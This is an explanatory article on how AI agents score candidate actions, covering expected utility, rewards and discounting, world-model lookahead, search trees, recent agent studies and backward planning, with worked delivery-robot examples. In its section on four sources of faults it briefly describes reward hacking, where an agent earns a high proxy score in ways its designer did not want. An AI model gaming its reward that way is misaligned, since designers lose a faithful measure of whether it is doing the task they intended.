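# How AI agents score candidate actions, and how the scoring shapes what they choose

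## Actions, outcomes and scores

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses what to do next, such as a delivery robot, a chess program, or software that books flights or writes code. At each decision point it has some options, its *candidate actions*, and it needs a way to tell the better ones from the worse. Most agents do this with numbers. An *evaluation function* is the whole rule that gives an action, a plan or an outcome a score, and the agent uses the scores to pick an action. The idea is nearly as old as the field. Claude Shannon suggested in 1950 that a computer could play chess using such a function, and might play better by modifying the function as it played. By 1959 Arthur Samuel had a checkers program that learned in roughly this way.

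The scores usually depend on consequences. According to *Agent Design Space*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the only reason to choose one action over another is that it leads to more desirable outcomes. The simplest way to specify what is desirable is a goal, a condition that either holds or fails, such as "Sam has coffee". Goals alone work badly when the world is uncertain. *Planning Under Uncertainty*, a chapter in an earlier edition of the textbook, points out that an agent whose only goal was to avoid injury in a car accident would never get into a car, walk along a pavement or even go down to the ground floor. Graded scores let an agent weigh a small risk of something bad against a large chance of something good. Many agents also have several *objectives*, such as speed and keeping out of people's way. Each objective has its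 own score, so these agents need a *combining rule* to turn the scores into one number or one ranking. The basic definitions need only one score per outcome.

### The lift and the stairs

Take a delivery robot on the ground floor with a parcel for someone upstairs. It can climb the stairs or try the lift, and its designer has scored each way the trip might go:

- **Stairs:** worth 8, for certain.
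- **Lift:** works with probability 0.7, and the trip is then worth 10. With probability 0.3 it is broken. The robot finds this out only at the lift door, and has to choose again:
  - wait for the lift: worth 2
  - turn back to the stairs: worth 5

This is a decision tree. Another section of the textbook, *One-Off Decisions*, explains how to read one, starting at the root. At some branchings the agent chooses the branch, and at others chance determines it. Each path ends in a leaf, which represents an outcome. The robot's tree has two choices with a chance event between them, and four leaves.

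The word "state" has different meanings in decision theory and reinforcement learning. In the statistician Leonard Savage's decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains it, states are features of the world that the agent cannot control and is unsure about, such as whether the lift is working this morning, while outcomes are what ultimately matters to the agent. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from the scores they receive, a state is the situation the agent is in, such as "at the lift door, lift broken", and actions move the agent from one state to another. The formulas below for sequences of actions use this second meaning.

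### Expected value

When an action can lead to several outcomes, the standard way to score it is to average over them:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

To find the *expected value* of an action a, an agent multiplies the probability of each outcome o that might follow by that outcome's score, then adds up the results. The sum is called expected utility when the scores stand for how desirable the outcomes are. Orthodox decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility.

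*One-Off Decisions* describes a different robot, which might fall down some stairs on its way to collect the mail. The chance of an accident is 20% on the short way and 1% on the long way. The robot can also wear pads, which slow it down but soften a fall. With pads, the short way is worth 35 if there is an accident and 95 if there isn't, so its expected value is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83. The expected value is 80.6 for the short way without pads, 79.2 for the long way without pads, and 74.55 for the long way with pads. Wearing pads and taking the short way therefore scores highest, but the margins are small. If the robot had no pads, the short way would lead by only 1.4 points, and an accident rate of 21.5% instead of 20% would put the long way ahead.

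Averaging scores makes sense only if the gaps between them show how much better one outcome is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two 50-50 gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If the numbers record only the order of preference, the 5 could just as well be a 10. The second gamble would then have the higher average, 5 against 3, though the order of the four outcomes stays the same.

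John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's remedy, which Frank Ramsey had anticipated, was to use gambles to measure the gaps between scores. In the lift tree, a smooth lift ride scores 10, a long wait scores 2, and turning back to the stairs scores 5, which is three-eighths of the way from 2 to 10. A designer who assigns these scores is therefore claiming that turning back is exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/8 chance of a smooth ride and a 5/8 chance of a long wait. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so doubling every score in the tree and adding one would change no decision.

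Not everyone accepts that a sensible agent must rank gambles by their averages. In a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No assignment of utilities to these sums makes both choices maximise expected utility, yet many people who choose this way see nothing irrational in it. Using expected value is therefore a design choice, though it remains the default in AI.

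### Rewards, policies and action values

An agent that acts many times needs a way to score whole sequences. The usual approach gives it a *reward*, a number for a single step:

R(s, a, s′) = the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′

The *return* is the total over an episode, meaning one complete run of the task, or over an unlimited future if the task never ends. Later rewards often count for less:

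G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, ten points that arrive one step late are worth nine. At γ = 0 the agent ignores everything after the next reward. *Decision Processes*, also from Poole and Mackworth's textbook, describes γ as either the counterpart of an interest rate or the probability that the agent is still running at the next step. Discounting also keeps the sum of future rewards finite. With γ = 0.8, that sum can never exceed five times the largest single reward.

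Other ways of totalling rewards can rank the same futures differently. An agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future is indifferent between receiving 1,000,000 followed by 1s for ever and receiving 0 followed by 1s for ever, because no finite stretch of rewards affects the average. But discounting follows from assumptions about preferences that the textbook calls quite strong. They exclude, for instance, cases where one reward is worth more because another came before it.

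To predict what comes next, the agent needs a *world model*. In the simplest case this is a table of transition probabilities:

P(s′ | s, a) = the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s

It also needs a *policy*, its rule for acting in each situation:

π(a | s) = the probability that the agent takes action a in state s

A policy without any randomness just names one action per state. Even so, the number of policies grows very fast. A robot on a ten-by-ten grid with four possible moves has 4¹⁰⁰ of them, about 10⁶⁰, far too many to try one by one. Agents get round this by scoring individual actions. The *action value*, usually written Q, is the expected return from taking an action now and following a stated policy afterwards:

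Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the expected return from state s′ under that policy. An action's value is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states.

*Decision Processes* illustrates this with Sam, who must decide each weekend whether to party or relax. Partying always gives the higher immediate reward, 10 against 7 when Sam is healthy and 2 against 0 when Sam is sick. But a sick Sam has a 50% chance of recovering after relaxing and only a 10% chance after partying. With γ = 0.8 and the best available policy afterwards, relaxing while sick has the higher action value, 23.81 against 22.0, despite its lower reward. When Sam is healthy, partying still has the higher value, but its lead shrinks from 3 points to about 0.6.

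An action's value is always relative to the policy the agent follows afterward. If the lift is broken, trying it has one value for a robot that then waits and another for one that turns back.

### Forward and backward evaluation

*Forward evaluation* scores an action by predicting its consequences. For example, the robot predicts what might happen if it presses the lift button, then scores those possible outcomes. *Backward evaluation* starts from outcomes and works back to the actions that lead, or led, to them.

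An agent can reason backward from an outcome either before or after it acts. In planning, which comes before, it starts from an outcome it wants, such as a parcel on the right desk, and uses a model of what leads to what to trace back through the steps that would bring it about. *Credit assignment* comes after the agent has acted and seen the result, and means working out from the record of its actions how much each one contributed. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Marvin Minsky's 1961 work and describe it as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. It is hard because feedback tends to arrive late and with little indication of its cause, so a lucky choice can be mistaken for a good one. If a delivery robot takes the lift and the lift works, the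 trip scores 10, but the robot would have made the same choice on a day when the lift was broken. The survey also finds that credit remains poorly defined mathematically, and that action values mostly serve as a stand-in for it.

The labels "forward" and "backward" have some support in the research literature. In *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020) compare planning with forward models, which predict the next state, and planning with backward models, which predict the states that might have come before. They call the first forethought and the second hindsight. The chance that a lift works when a robot presses the button is the same whatever the robot's habits. But inferring how the robot reached the second floor depends on those habits, such as whether it always takes the stairs. Chelu and colleagues show that a backward model depends on the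 agent's policy in this way even when the model is given the action the agent took. In their small test problems, backward models did better where many states lead to a few, and forward models did better where a few states lead to many.

"Forward" and "backward" have another meaning in reinforcement learning, where the "forward view" and "backward view" are two ways of computing nearly the same learning update. The forward view uses the rewards that follow a state, while the backward view passes each new prediction error back to the states just visited.

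### Four things that are easy to confuse

When an agent does something unwelcome, the fault can lie in any of four places.

| | For the delivery robot | A fault in this place alone |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer wants | Prompt deliveries that bother nobody | The designer never considered people who depend on the lift |
| The evaluation function | The scores 10, 8, 5 and 2, and the rule for averaging them | The scores reflect speed and leave out damage to parcels |
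| The prediction fed into it | The lift works 70% of the time | The true figure is 40% |
| The rule that picks an action | Take the action with the highest score | The robot still picks at random one time in ten, a leftover from training |

These faults can look alike to an observer. A robot that waits for an hour at a broken lift may score waiting too highly, or it may wrongly forecast that the lift will be repaired within minutes. It may also have picked an action at random, or its designer may really prefer to keep robots off the stairs. The faults need different fixes. More data about the lift will improve the forecast but won't correct a bad score. If the score is bad enough, a better forecast will only make the robot reach the wrong outcome more reliably.

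The gap between what the designer wants and what the evaluation function measures gets the most attention in AI safety. Designers' wishes are hard to measure, so they score a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as delivery time. An agent can then earn a high score in a way the designer did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. The gap can also exist without the agent exploiting the proxy. *One-Off Decisions* notes that the utility behind aircraft maintenance decisions is often company profit, with accidents as one of the costs, though one might hope the aim was to minimise accidents. The evaluation function may also need to reflect more than one person's wishes. *Planning Under Uncertainty* describes a diagnostic program that a company sells to a doctor. The program's advice could reflect the values of the company, the doctor, the patient or society at large, and its evaluation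 function will contain some mixture of these, whether or not anyone chose that mixture deliberately.

While an agent is still learning, its scores are only estimates. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it can settle on a mediocre action and never return to a better one that happened to do poorly on the first few tries. Many learning agents therefore try a lower-scoring action now and then.

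An evaluation function is a "scoring rule" in the everyday sense of a rule that assigns points, but statisticians use the term more narrowly, for a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Such a formula is a *proper scoring rule* if forecasters expect their best grade when they report what they believe. In the lift example, a proper scoring rule would grade the forecast of 0.7, but it would not help decide whether a working lift should be worth 10.

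## Predicting what each action will lead to

An agent that evaluates forward goes round a loop at every decision point:

1. Propose some candidate actions.
2. Simulate each one with the world model.
3. Score the predicted results.
4. Choose the candidate with the best score and carry it out.
5. Observe what really happened, and start again from there.

In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models for language-model agents, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the core of this loop "propose–simulate–score". The agent usually discards its simulations after each real action, because it can then observe the actual result. A bad forecast about the sixth step therefore does harm only if it changes which action the agent takes first.

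### The lift tree, worked forward

In the delivery robot's tree, the stairs score a certain 8. To score the lift, which works 70% of the time, the simulation needs some rule for what the robot does when it finds the lift broken. Suppose the programmer gave this no thought, and the simulated robot simply waits:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

That is less than 8, so the robot takes the stairs.

The score of 7.6 is right for a robot that waits when the lift is broken. If the simulated robot instead tossed a coin between waiting and turning back, a broken lift would be worth 3.5 on average, the lift would score 8.05, and the real robot would press the button. The choice flips once the chance of turning back exceeds four in nine. The probability of a working lift and the scores of the four outcomes are the same throughout, so the change in choice comes entirely from the assumption about what the robot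 will do later. The next section shows how to find the right assumption by solving the tree from its leaves.

### How many candidates, and how far ahead

In a game with few possible actions, an agent can preview all of them. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write programs that imitate Atari games, then used them to preview every available action from the current moment. An agent that types search queries can't list every possible query, so it samples a handful of candidates from its language model and can choose only among those. Sampling more candidates improves the odds of including a good one, but it requires more simulation and gives the agent more chances to be misled by a bad prediction.

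Looking further ahead quickly takes more computation. A robot with four possible moves at each step has about a million ten-step sequences to consider (4¹⁰). Errors also accumulate, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. If a model is right 90% of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, it gets five steps in a row right only 59% of the time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, measured this trade-off on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. The predicted facts became less accurate as the agent looked further ahead, but its success rate rose up to three steps and then fell. Their agent chooses its depth, the number of steps to look ahead, at each decision, and can choose zero for a trivial move. In the version with extra training, a small added layer predicts the useful depth. To make its first training labels,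 Liu and colleagues scored each depth by how likely it made an expert's next action, minus a penalty per step, and picked the depth with the highest score. Reinforcement learning then refined the choice, again with a penalty for every simulated step. Adaptive depth beat both fixed and randomly varied depth, and used less computation than long fixed lookahead.

Designers also choose how long a single step lasts. A character in an Atari game barely moves in one frame, so Dong and colleagues held each candidate action for 8 frames in three of their games and for 16 in the skiing game.

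### Valuing the point where simulation stops

A simulation that stops before the task ends needs a number for everything still to come. For a simulation of n steps, the usual score is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

where V(sₙ) is the estimated return from the last simulated state onwards. This end-point value carries the same hidden assumption as the lift tree. Suppose the robot looks one step ahead, reaches "at the lift door, lift broken" and stops there. If it learned its values from the records of robots that always waited, V is 2 and the lift again scores 7.6.

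Designers can write the end-point value by hand. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in experiments with the board game Diplomacy. It values a predicted board by counting the supply centres the agent would own and adding 0.1 for each of its surviving units. Supply centres are the places that decide the game.

The alternative is to learn the value from experience. *Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for small research agents, which answer hard questions by searching the web and reading pages. Zhou and colleagues collected real sessions and labelled each partial session by how the full session ended. The label was 0 if the final answer was wrong and 0.95 raised to the number of steps remaining if it was right, so a session four steps from a correct answer got about 0.81. A model trained on these labels ranks partial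 sessions by likely outcome and closeness to the end. Zhou and colleagues caution that its output is not a calibrated probability that a given agent will succeed. Several agents produced the sessions, so the value reflects a mix of how those agents act in the remaining steps.

### Averaging over chance and over other people

An expected value needs the probabilities of the possible outcomes, but a language model used as a simulator often predicts only one. If the robot's simulator returned only the most likely outcome, it would always predict that the lift works, and the score would be 10. To get 7.6, the simulator has to supply probabilities, or the agent has to run it many times and average the results.

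Other people add another layer of uncertainty. Ni and colleagues split the forecast into two parts:

P(outcome | my action) = Σ P(others' actions | my action) × P(outcome | everyone's actions)

Predicting what an action will lead to takes a forecast of what everyone else will do and knowledge of how the world responds once everybody has acted. Both depend on what has happened so far, and the prediction sums over everything the others might do. Chess programs traditionally make this forecast by assuming that the opponent will play their best move. This assumption works less well when there are several players, moves are secret, or motives only partly conflict.

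### Search trees

Game-playing programs apply the loop at many depths at once, building a tree of possible continuations. They can't explore it all, so they need a rule for where to look next. One rule used in programs for Go and chess, which Zhou and colleagues adopt, starts at the root and at each branching follows the candidate with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(N_parent + 1) / (1 + N)

Q is the candidate's average value so far, N is the number of times the search has tried it, N_parent is the number of times the search has visited the position the candidate starts from, and P is how promising the candidate looked beforehand. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours candidates it has tried less often.

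Suppose a search has passed through the robot's starting position eight times, taking the stairs six times and the lift twice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stairs have averaged 0.80 and the lift 0.76. With c = 1 and P = ½ for each, the stairs get 0.80 + 0.5 × 3/7 = 1.01 and the lift gets 0.76 + 0.5 × 3/3 = 1.26, so the next pass takes the lift. When a pass reaches the edge of the tree, the program estimates the value there and includes it in the averages along the path. When the search ends, the program chooses whichever first move it tried most often.

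Language models can fill every role in such a search. A survey by Li and colleagues describes RAP, a 2023 system in which one model both proposed moves and predicted their results. On a block-stacking puzzle, a model with 33 billion parameters using RAP outperformed GPT-4 reasoning step by step without a search. Another system in the survey translated the rules of games into Python and used the resulting program to search for moves. It matched or beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of the games tested. If the program is correct, its predictions don't drift as the search gets deeper.

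In open-ended text settings, agents often look only one step ahead. The simulator may predict a whole web page or just what the action would change on it. Even this takes many model calls. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that needs K + 2 calls per step for K candidates. With five candidates, that is seven calls per step, or about seventy for a ten-step task. Simulation can still be more practical than trying the candidates for real, because an agent that buys things or deletes files can't try every option and undo the bad ones.

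### An exact simulator that made agents worse

Accurate predictions don't guarantee better choices. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulator to nine vision-language models (models that take in images as well as text) from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Four of the tasks required the models to act: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a target location, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes into place in the puzzle game Sokoban. For these tasks the simulator was a copy of the environment itself, so wrong predictions can't explain the results.

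Qian and colleagues compared three modes. The models either did not know that the simulator existed, could use it whenever they liked, or had to simulate actions before taking them.

Optional access to simulation lowered the average success rate of six of the nine models and left one unchanged. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved, from 47% to 48% and from 41% to 43% respectively. GPT-5 improved much more on the frozen lake, from 77% to 89%, but did slightly worse in navigation. Qian and colleagues summarise the losses as up to 5%, though in their detailed results Llama-4-Maverick fell by eight points, from 35% to 27%. Compulsory simulation lowered success rates more than optional access did.

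Some models rarely used the simulator. GPT-5 called it at least once in 21% of the acting tasks, and the smallest Qwen model in 7%. On a separate set of questions about images, where a video generator served as the simulator, five of the nine models used it in fewer than 1% of cases and GPT-5 never did. Low use can't fully explain the poor results, however, because Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in almost every acting task and its performance fell the most.

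The models also handled the predictions badly. Qian and colleagues put the rate of misuse at about 15%. Some models planned repeatedly without acting. Others simulated a single guess and took a plausible-looking result as confirmation, when simulating several rival guesses might have exposed the error. Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, but the calls may not be the cause, since a model that is already failing may run more simulations. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the GPT-5 results give some reason to think newer ones would do better.

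### When other people decide the outcome

In Diplomacy, seven players secretly write orders for armies and fleets on a map of Europe, and all the orders take effect at once. The rules determine the next board exactly from the current board and everyone's orders, so the players are the only source of uncertainty. Ni and colleagues asked language models to predict the next board in recorded human games, once with everyone's orders and once with only the agent's own. They counted a prediction as correct only if every piece was in the right place.

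| Model | Given everyone's orders | Given only the agent's orders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 20,000 examples | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 320,000 examples | 93.8% | 24.4% |
| GPT-6-Sol, no fine-tuning, low reasoning effort | 40.5% | 7.5% |

With sixteen times as much training data, the 8-billion-parameter model learned the rules almost perfectly but barely improved at predicting what the other players would do. In the phases where armies move and fight, its accuracy was 1.9% when it wasn't given the other players' orders. Ni and colleagues got the same accuracy by simply carrying out the agent's own orders and leaving everyone else in place.

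The measure is strict, since one misplaced army makes the whole board prediction wrong. A forecaster with a 90% chance of getting each of twenty independent orders right would get all twenty right only 12% of the time. When Ni and colleagues asked the fine-tuned 8B model to write out the other players' orders, it got only about 31% of them right. Having it write out those orders before predicting the board raised its accuracy only from 20.8% to 22.9%.

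The gap was smaller on Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. The model had to predict whether a price would fall, stay put or rise within an hour. The fine-tuned 8B model was right 65.5% of the time when given all traders' orders and 60.2% when given only the agent's. Many of the test cases began with the agent placing a large order, which can drive the price. In those cases, knowing the other traders' orders raised a smaller fine-tuned model's accuracy by only about one point, compared with about 22 points when the agent was idle.

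Errors grew over longer simulations. Ni and colleagues ran the Diplomacy models for five steps, using each predicted board as the input for the next step. They scored the results piece by piece because almost no complete board was correct by the fifth step. When given every player's orders, the fine-tuned 8B model scored 94.1 out of 100 at that step, compared with 97.9 when it received the true board at each step. When given only the agent's orders, it scored 55.4, compared with 86.5 with true boards.

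An agent mainly needs a simulator to show how the outcomes of its candidate actions differ. Ni and colleagues replaced the agent's orders with alternatives that should have left the next board exactly the same. The 8B model still predicted a change in 59.6% of these cases when it wasn't given the other players' orders, and in 29.4% when it was. A likely reason is that the model generates new orders for the opponents with each candidate, so one candidate can look better only because it was tested against weaker opposing orders. Testing all the candidates against the same predicted orders should remove that part of the error, though those orders could still be wrong.

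These faults carried over into play. The agent faced six opponents controlled by a program trained to imitate human players, and it succeeded if it held at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. When the agent planned inside the fine-tuned 8B simulator without the opponents' orders, 82.8% of its plans succeeded there, but only 42.2% succeeded when Ni and colleagues replayed them in the real game. The same agent succeeded 65.0% of the time when it played the real game directly, though this comparison slightly favours direct play, because the agent could react to surprises. When the simulator was given the opponents' orders, its success rate was much closer to the real one, with 55.6% of plans succeeding inside it and 50.6% on replay.

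Offering more candidates helped only when the simulator was given the opponents' orders. The agent then won more supply centres as its choices increased, and with ten candidates a well-trained simulator did almost as well as the game's actual rules engine. Without those orders, the same simulator brought almost no benefit. When Ni and colleagues went up to 32 candidates in this harder setting, the simulator's predicted gain for the chosen action kept rising, but the agent's actual gain did not. A wider search finds more overrated actions as well as more good ones, a problem covered in "Choosing when the scores contain errors".

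### Where lookahead has helped

Other studies from 2026 report large gains. The table sets some of them beside the results of Qian and colleagues.

| Study | Agent and task | Simulator | Success without lookahead | Success with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | GPT-5, four acting tasks | Exact copy | 47% | 48% |
| Qian and colleagues | Llama-4-Maverick, the same tasks | Exact copy | 35% | 27% |
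| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, online shopping | Trained | 14.5% | 25.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o, online shopping | Trained | 19.0% | 26.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, household tasks | Trained | 19.3% | 41.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, research questions | Trained | 13.6% | 41.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, research questions | Trained | 22.3% | 50.5% |

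In all the cases with large gains, such as the web shop and the kitchen, the outcome depends mainly on what the agent does. The agent does not have to predict what other people are secretly planning, which the Diplomacy simulators failed to do.

The simulators had also learned from the kind of environment they were predicting. Zhou and colleagues tried asking the agent's own language model, instead of a trained simulator, to imagine the results and judge them. The 4B agent's average accuracy over five sets of questions fell from 8.3% to 8.0%. With their trained simulator and value estimator, and also four candidates per step, it reached 18.8%.

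A simulator's usefulness also depends on what it is trained to get right. Huang and colleagues note that a predicted shop page can match the real one almost word for word and still leave out the one product the customer wants. When they deleted either irrelevant items or the target product from pages, a standard measure of text similarity rated the loss of the target as the less serious change. So they trained their simulator on a different measure. A fixed reference model estimates how likely the recorded next action is, given the real page and given the predicted page, and training penalizes any gap between the two estimates. It also penalizes predicted pages that make the right action too obvious, because a simulator that is too easy makes weak agents look better than they are. In a text adventure game, a very small model succeeded in a conventionally trained simulator on 42.5% of the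 tasks it failed in the real game. The new training cut this to 9.5%. The improvement was modest when the simulator was used to choose actions in the web shop. A conventional simulator raised Qwen3-8B's success rate to 24.0%, and the new one raised it to 25.5%.

Predicting results is also of little use to an agent that can't tell which results are good. Zhou and colleagues tested prediction and judgement separately on GAIA, a set of research questions, again with the 4B agent and four candidates per step. When the agent tried every candidate for real and a prompted language model judged the results, accuracy was 16.5%, not far above the 13.6% of the agent alone. Replacing that judge with the trained value estimator raised accuracy to 38.8%. Using simulated results instead of real ones lowered it to 29.1%, but the agent no longer had to carry out the actions it rejected. With the estimator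 and no simulated results, accuracy was 23.3%, so this agent gained more from better judgement than from better predictions.

This partly explains why exact simulators helped so little in the tests by Qian and colleagues. The models had to decide when to simulate, what to try and how to interpret the result, and requiring a model to call a simulator doesn't ensure that it compares several actions. In the systems of Huang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, a fixed procedure generates several candidates, simulates all of them and compares the results at every step.

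The household results don't fully fit this explanation. In the version without extra training, Liu and colleagues' agent chooses how far to look ahead, reads one imagined future, reflects on it and acts. It doesn't compare candidate actions, yet its overall success rate more than doubled. Success on tasks that involve picking up and placing an object rose from 25.7% to 82.9%, while success on heating tasks stayed at 12.5%. The tasks were in text, not images, and the imagined futures could run for several steps, so any of these differences might matter. None of these studies tests the same model both with a fixed procedure and with the freedom to choose when to simulate.

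A simulator can be useful even if it is far from perfect. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, Dong and colleagues compared each simulated prediction with what happened in the real game from the same starting point. For the actions the agent went on to choose, their program predicted the character's exact position 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method, and the agent reached five of the game's eight subgoals. Each result comes from a separate run, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the progress came from better predictions.

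Strong agents have less to gain, and considering more candidates can reduce that gain. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agent's score on GAIA rose from 57.3% to 62.1% with four candidates per step, but was back at 57.3% with 32. In 14 of the 40 combinations of eight agents and five question sets, 32 candidates did worse than the best smaller number, so the number of candidates needs tuning for each agent and task.

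## Working backward from the outcomes wanted

To score the lift, the forward simulation had to assume what the delivery robot would do if the lift was broken. An agent can instead work this out by solving the tree from its leaves, a method called *backward induction*.

### Solving the last choice first

The last choice in the robot's tree comes at the door of a broken lift, where waiting is worth 2 and turning back is worth 5. The robot would turn back, so standing at a broken lift is worth 5. That number replaces everything beyond the lift door, and the lift is worth

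0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5

This beats the 8 for the stairs, so the robot should press the button. The lift is now the better choice whenever it works more than 60% of the time, compared with more than 75% for a robot that always waited.

The same method handles longer tasks, such as Sam's choice between partying and relaxing. If one weekend is left, Sam should party, which is worth 10 to a healthy Sam and 2 to a sick one. Suppose instead that two weekends are left, Sam is sick, and γ is 0.8. Relaxing gives a 50% chance of recovery and is worth 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 4.8. Partying gives a 10% chance of recovery and is worth 2 + 0.8 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2) = 4.24. So Sam should relax the first weekend and party the second.

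The general form is the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V\*(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′)]

V\*(s) is the best expected return available from state s. The part after "max" is the formula for an action's value, except that the agent follows the best policy afterwards instead of a given one.

Backward induction saves a lot of work because it scores each state once per step, however many routes lead there. For a robot on a ten-by-ten grid with four moves and ten steps to go, it takes 100 × 4 × 10 = 4,000 action scores to cover every starting square. Checking every sequence of moves would mean scoring about a million sequences from each square. If a task has no last step, the agent can start with a guess for every state, such as zero, and apply the equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.8,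 at most 11% of it remains after ten rounds.

The method needs the probability and reward of every transition, and a manageable number of states. It also assumes that the agent will make the best choice later, so the score of 8.5 would be too high for a robot whose software makes it wait at broken lifts.

### From a goal to the steps that reach it

Backward induction scores every state, including many that have nothing to do with the task. An agent with a definite goal can start from the goal and consider only actions that help to reach it. In the classical planning problem, as Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, describe it, the planner receives a description of the present state, a condition that must hold at the end, and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions and effects. *Goal regression* finds an action that brings about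 part of the goal, then works out what must be true just before that action:

new goal = old goal − what the action brings about + the action's preconditions

The action must not undo any other part of the goal. The planner repeats this until the present state satisfies the new goal.

Suppose the robot and the parcel are both in the lobby, the robot's gripper is empty, and the goal is to have the parcel on a desk upstairs.

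1. Putting the parcel down on the desk achieves the goal. The robot must be at the desk and holding the parcel.
2. Climbing the stairs gets the robot to the desk. The robot must start in the lobby, and it must already be holding the parcel, because climbing won't put the parcel in its gripper.
3. Picking up the parcel gets it into the gripper. The robot and the parcel must both be in the lobby, and the gripper must be empty. All of this is true now, so the planner stops.

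Read from the bottom up, the plan is to pick up the parcel, climb the stairs and put the parcel down. The planner can still choose a wrong action. At the second step, it might have tried picking up the parcel at the desk, but the parcel would already have to be there.

Regression has fewer sequences to try than forward search when few actions lead into the goal and many lead out of the start. If the robot has ten possible actions at every step, forward search has 1,000 three-step sequences to try. If only two actions could have produced each condition, regression has eight. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (Ren, Ichter and Majumdar, 2024) gives the example of a bedroom at the end of a long, narrow hallway. A planner that starts from the bedroom has to go through the hallway, while one that starts elsewhere in the house has many other places to try first. Mathematical proofs can be similar,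 with many possible opening steps but only a few that could come last. Forward search has the advantage when a goal is easy to satisfy in many ways, such as "be anywhere outside the building".

### What a yes-or-no goal leaves out

All four leaves of the lift tree end with the parcel delivered. A planner whose goal is "parcel delivered" therefore treats them as equally good, although the designer scored them 10, 8, 5 and 2.

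Haddawy and Hanks trace this to three features of such goals. Only the final state counts, a near miss counts as a complete failure, and every plan that succeeds is as good as any other, whatever resources it uses. The planner therefore can't represent instructions such as "be there by noon, though slightly late is acceptable", "bring these three books, or two if one is on loan" or "run these errands, but save fuel". It also ignores how bad a failure would be, because all failures count the same. Suppose one plan succeeds 95% of the time and otherwise sends the robot falling down the stairs, while another succeeds 94% of the time and otherwise fails to deliver but causes no damage. A planner that maximises its chance of success picks the first.

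Haddawy and Hanks showed in earlier work that maximising the probability of reaching the goal is guaranteed to agree with maximising expected utility exactly when utility takes just two values, a high one for every success and a low one for every failure.

Replacing the goal with an arbitrary utility function would fix this, but the planner could no longer use the goal to guide its search. It would have to build complete plans, predict every outcome and compare them, with no indication of how to repair a bad one. As a compromise, Haddawy and Hanks propose keeping the goals and giving each one its own utility function, which can reflect deadlines and partial success, and adding another for resources used. The planner can then work from the goals and judge a plan before it is complete. "Combining the scores for several objectives" covers how to weigh these separate scores.

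Most planners of the time used plain yes-or-no goals. Haddawy and Hanks found 67 papers with clearly defined planning algorithms at three conferences between 1992 and 1996, and 55 of them used goals of this kind.

### Language models planning backward

A language model can plan forward or backward if asked. Ren and colleagues tested this on three kinds of puzzle, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model had to find the shortest path through a network of points, turn one list of numbers into another using a few operations, or restack coloured blocks. It could propose up to six plans, then had to check them itself and submit one.

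GPT-4o planned better in whichever direction an ordinary search program would have needed fewer steps. But it was generally worse at planning backward than forward, sometimes by a wide margin. Ren and colleagues suspect this is because language models write from left to right and learn mostly from text that reasons forward.

Their fix was to flip the puzzle, swapping the start and the goal, and have the model plan forward as usual. The model then reverses the order of the steps and inverts each one, so that "put yellow on red" becomes "unstack yellow from red". In the last column of the table, each attempt used the original or the flipped puzzle at random.

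| Puzzle | Forward | Backward | Flipped | Original or flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two-way links, 12 points | 82.5% | 74.5% | 84.5% | 93.5% |
| Network with one-way links, 12 points | 62.5% | 29.0% | 67.0% | 80.0% |
| Number lists (shift, reverse, swap) | 50.0% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% |
| Coloured blocks | 39.5% | 20.5% | 34.5% | 48.5% |

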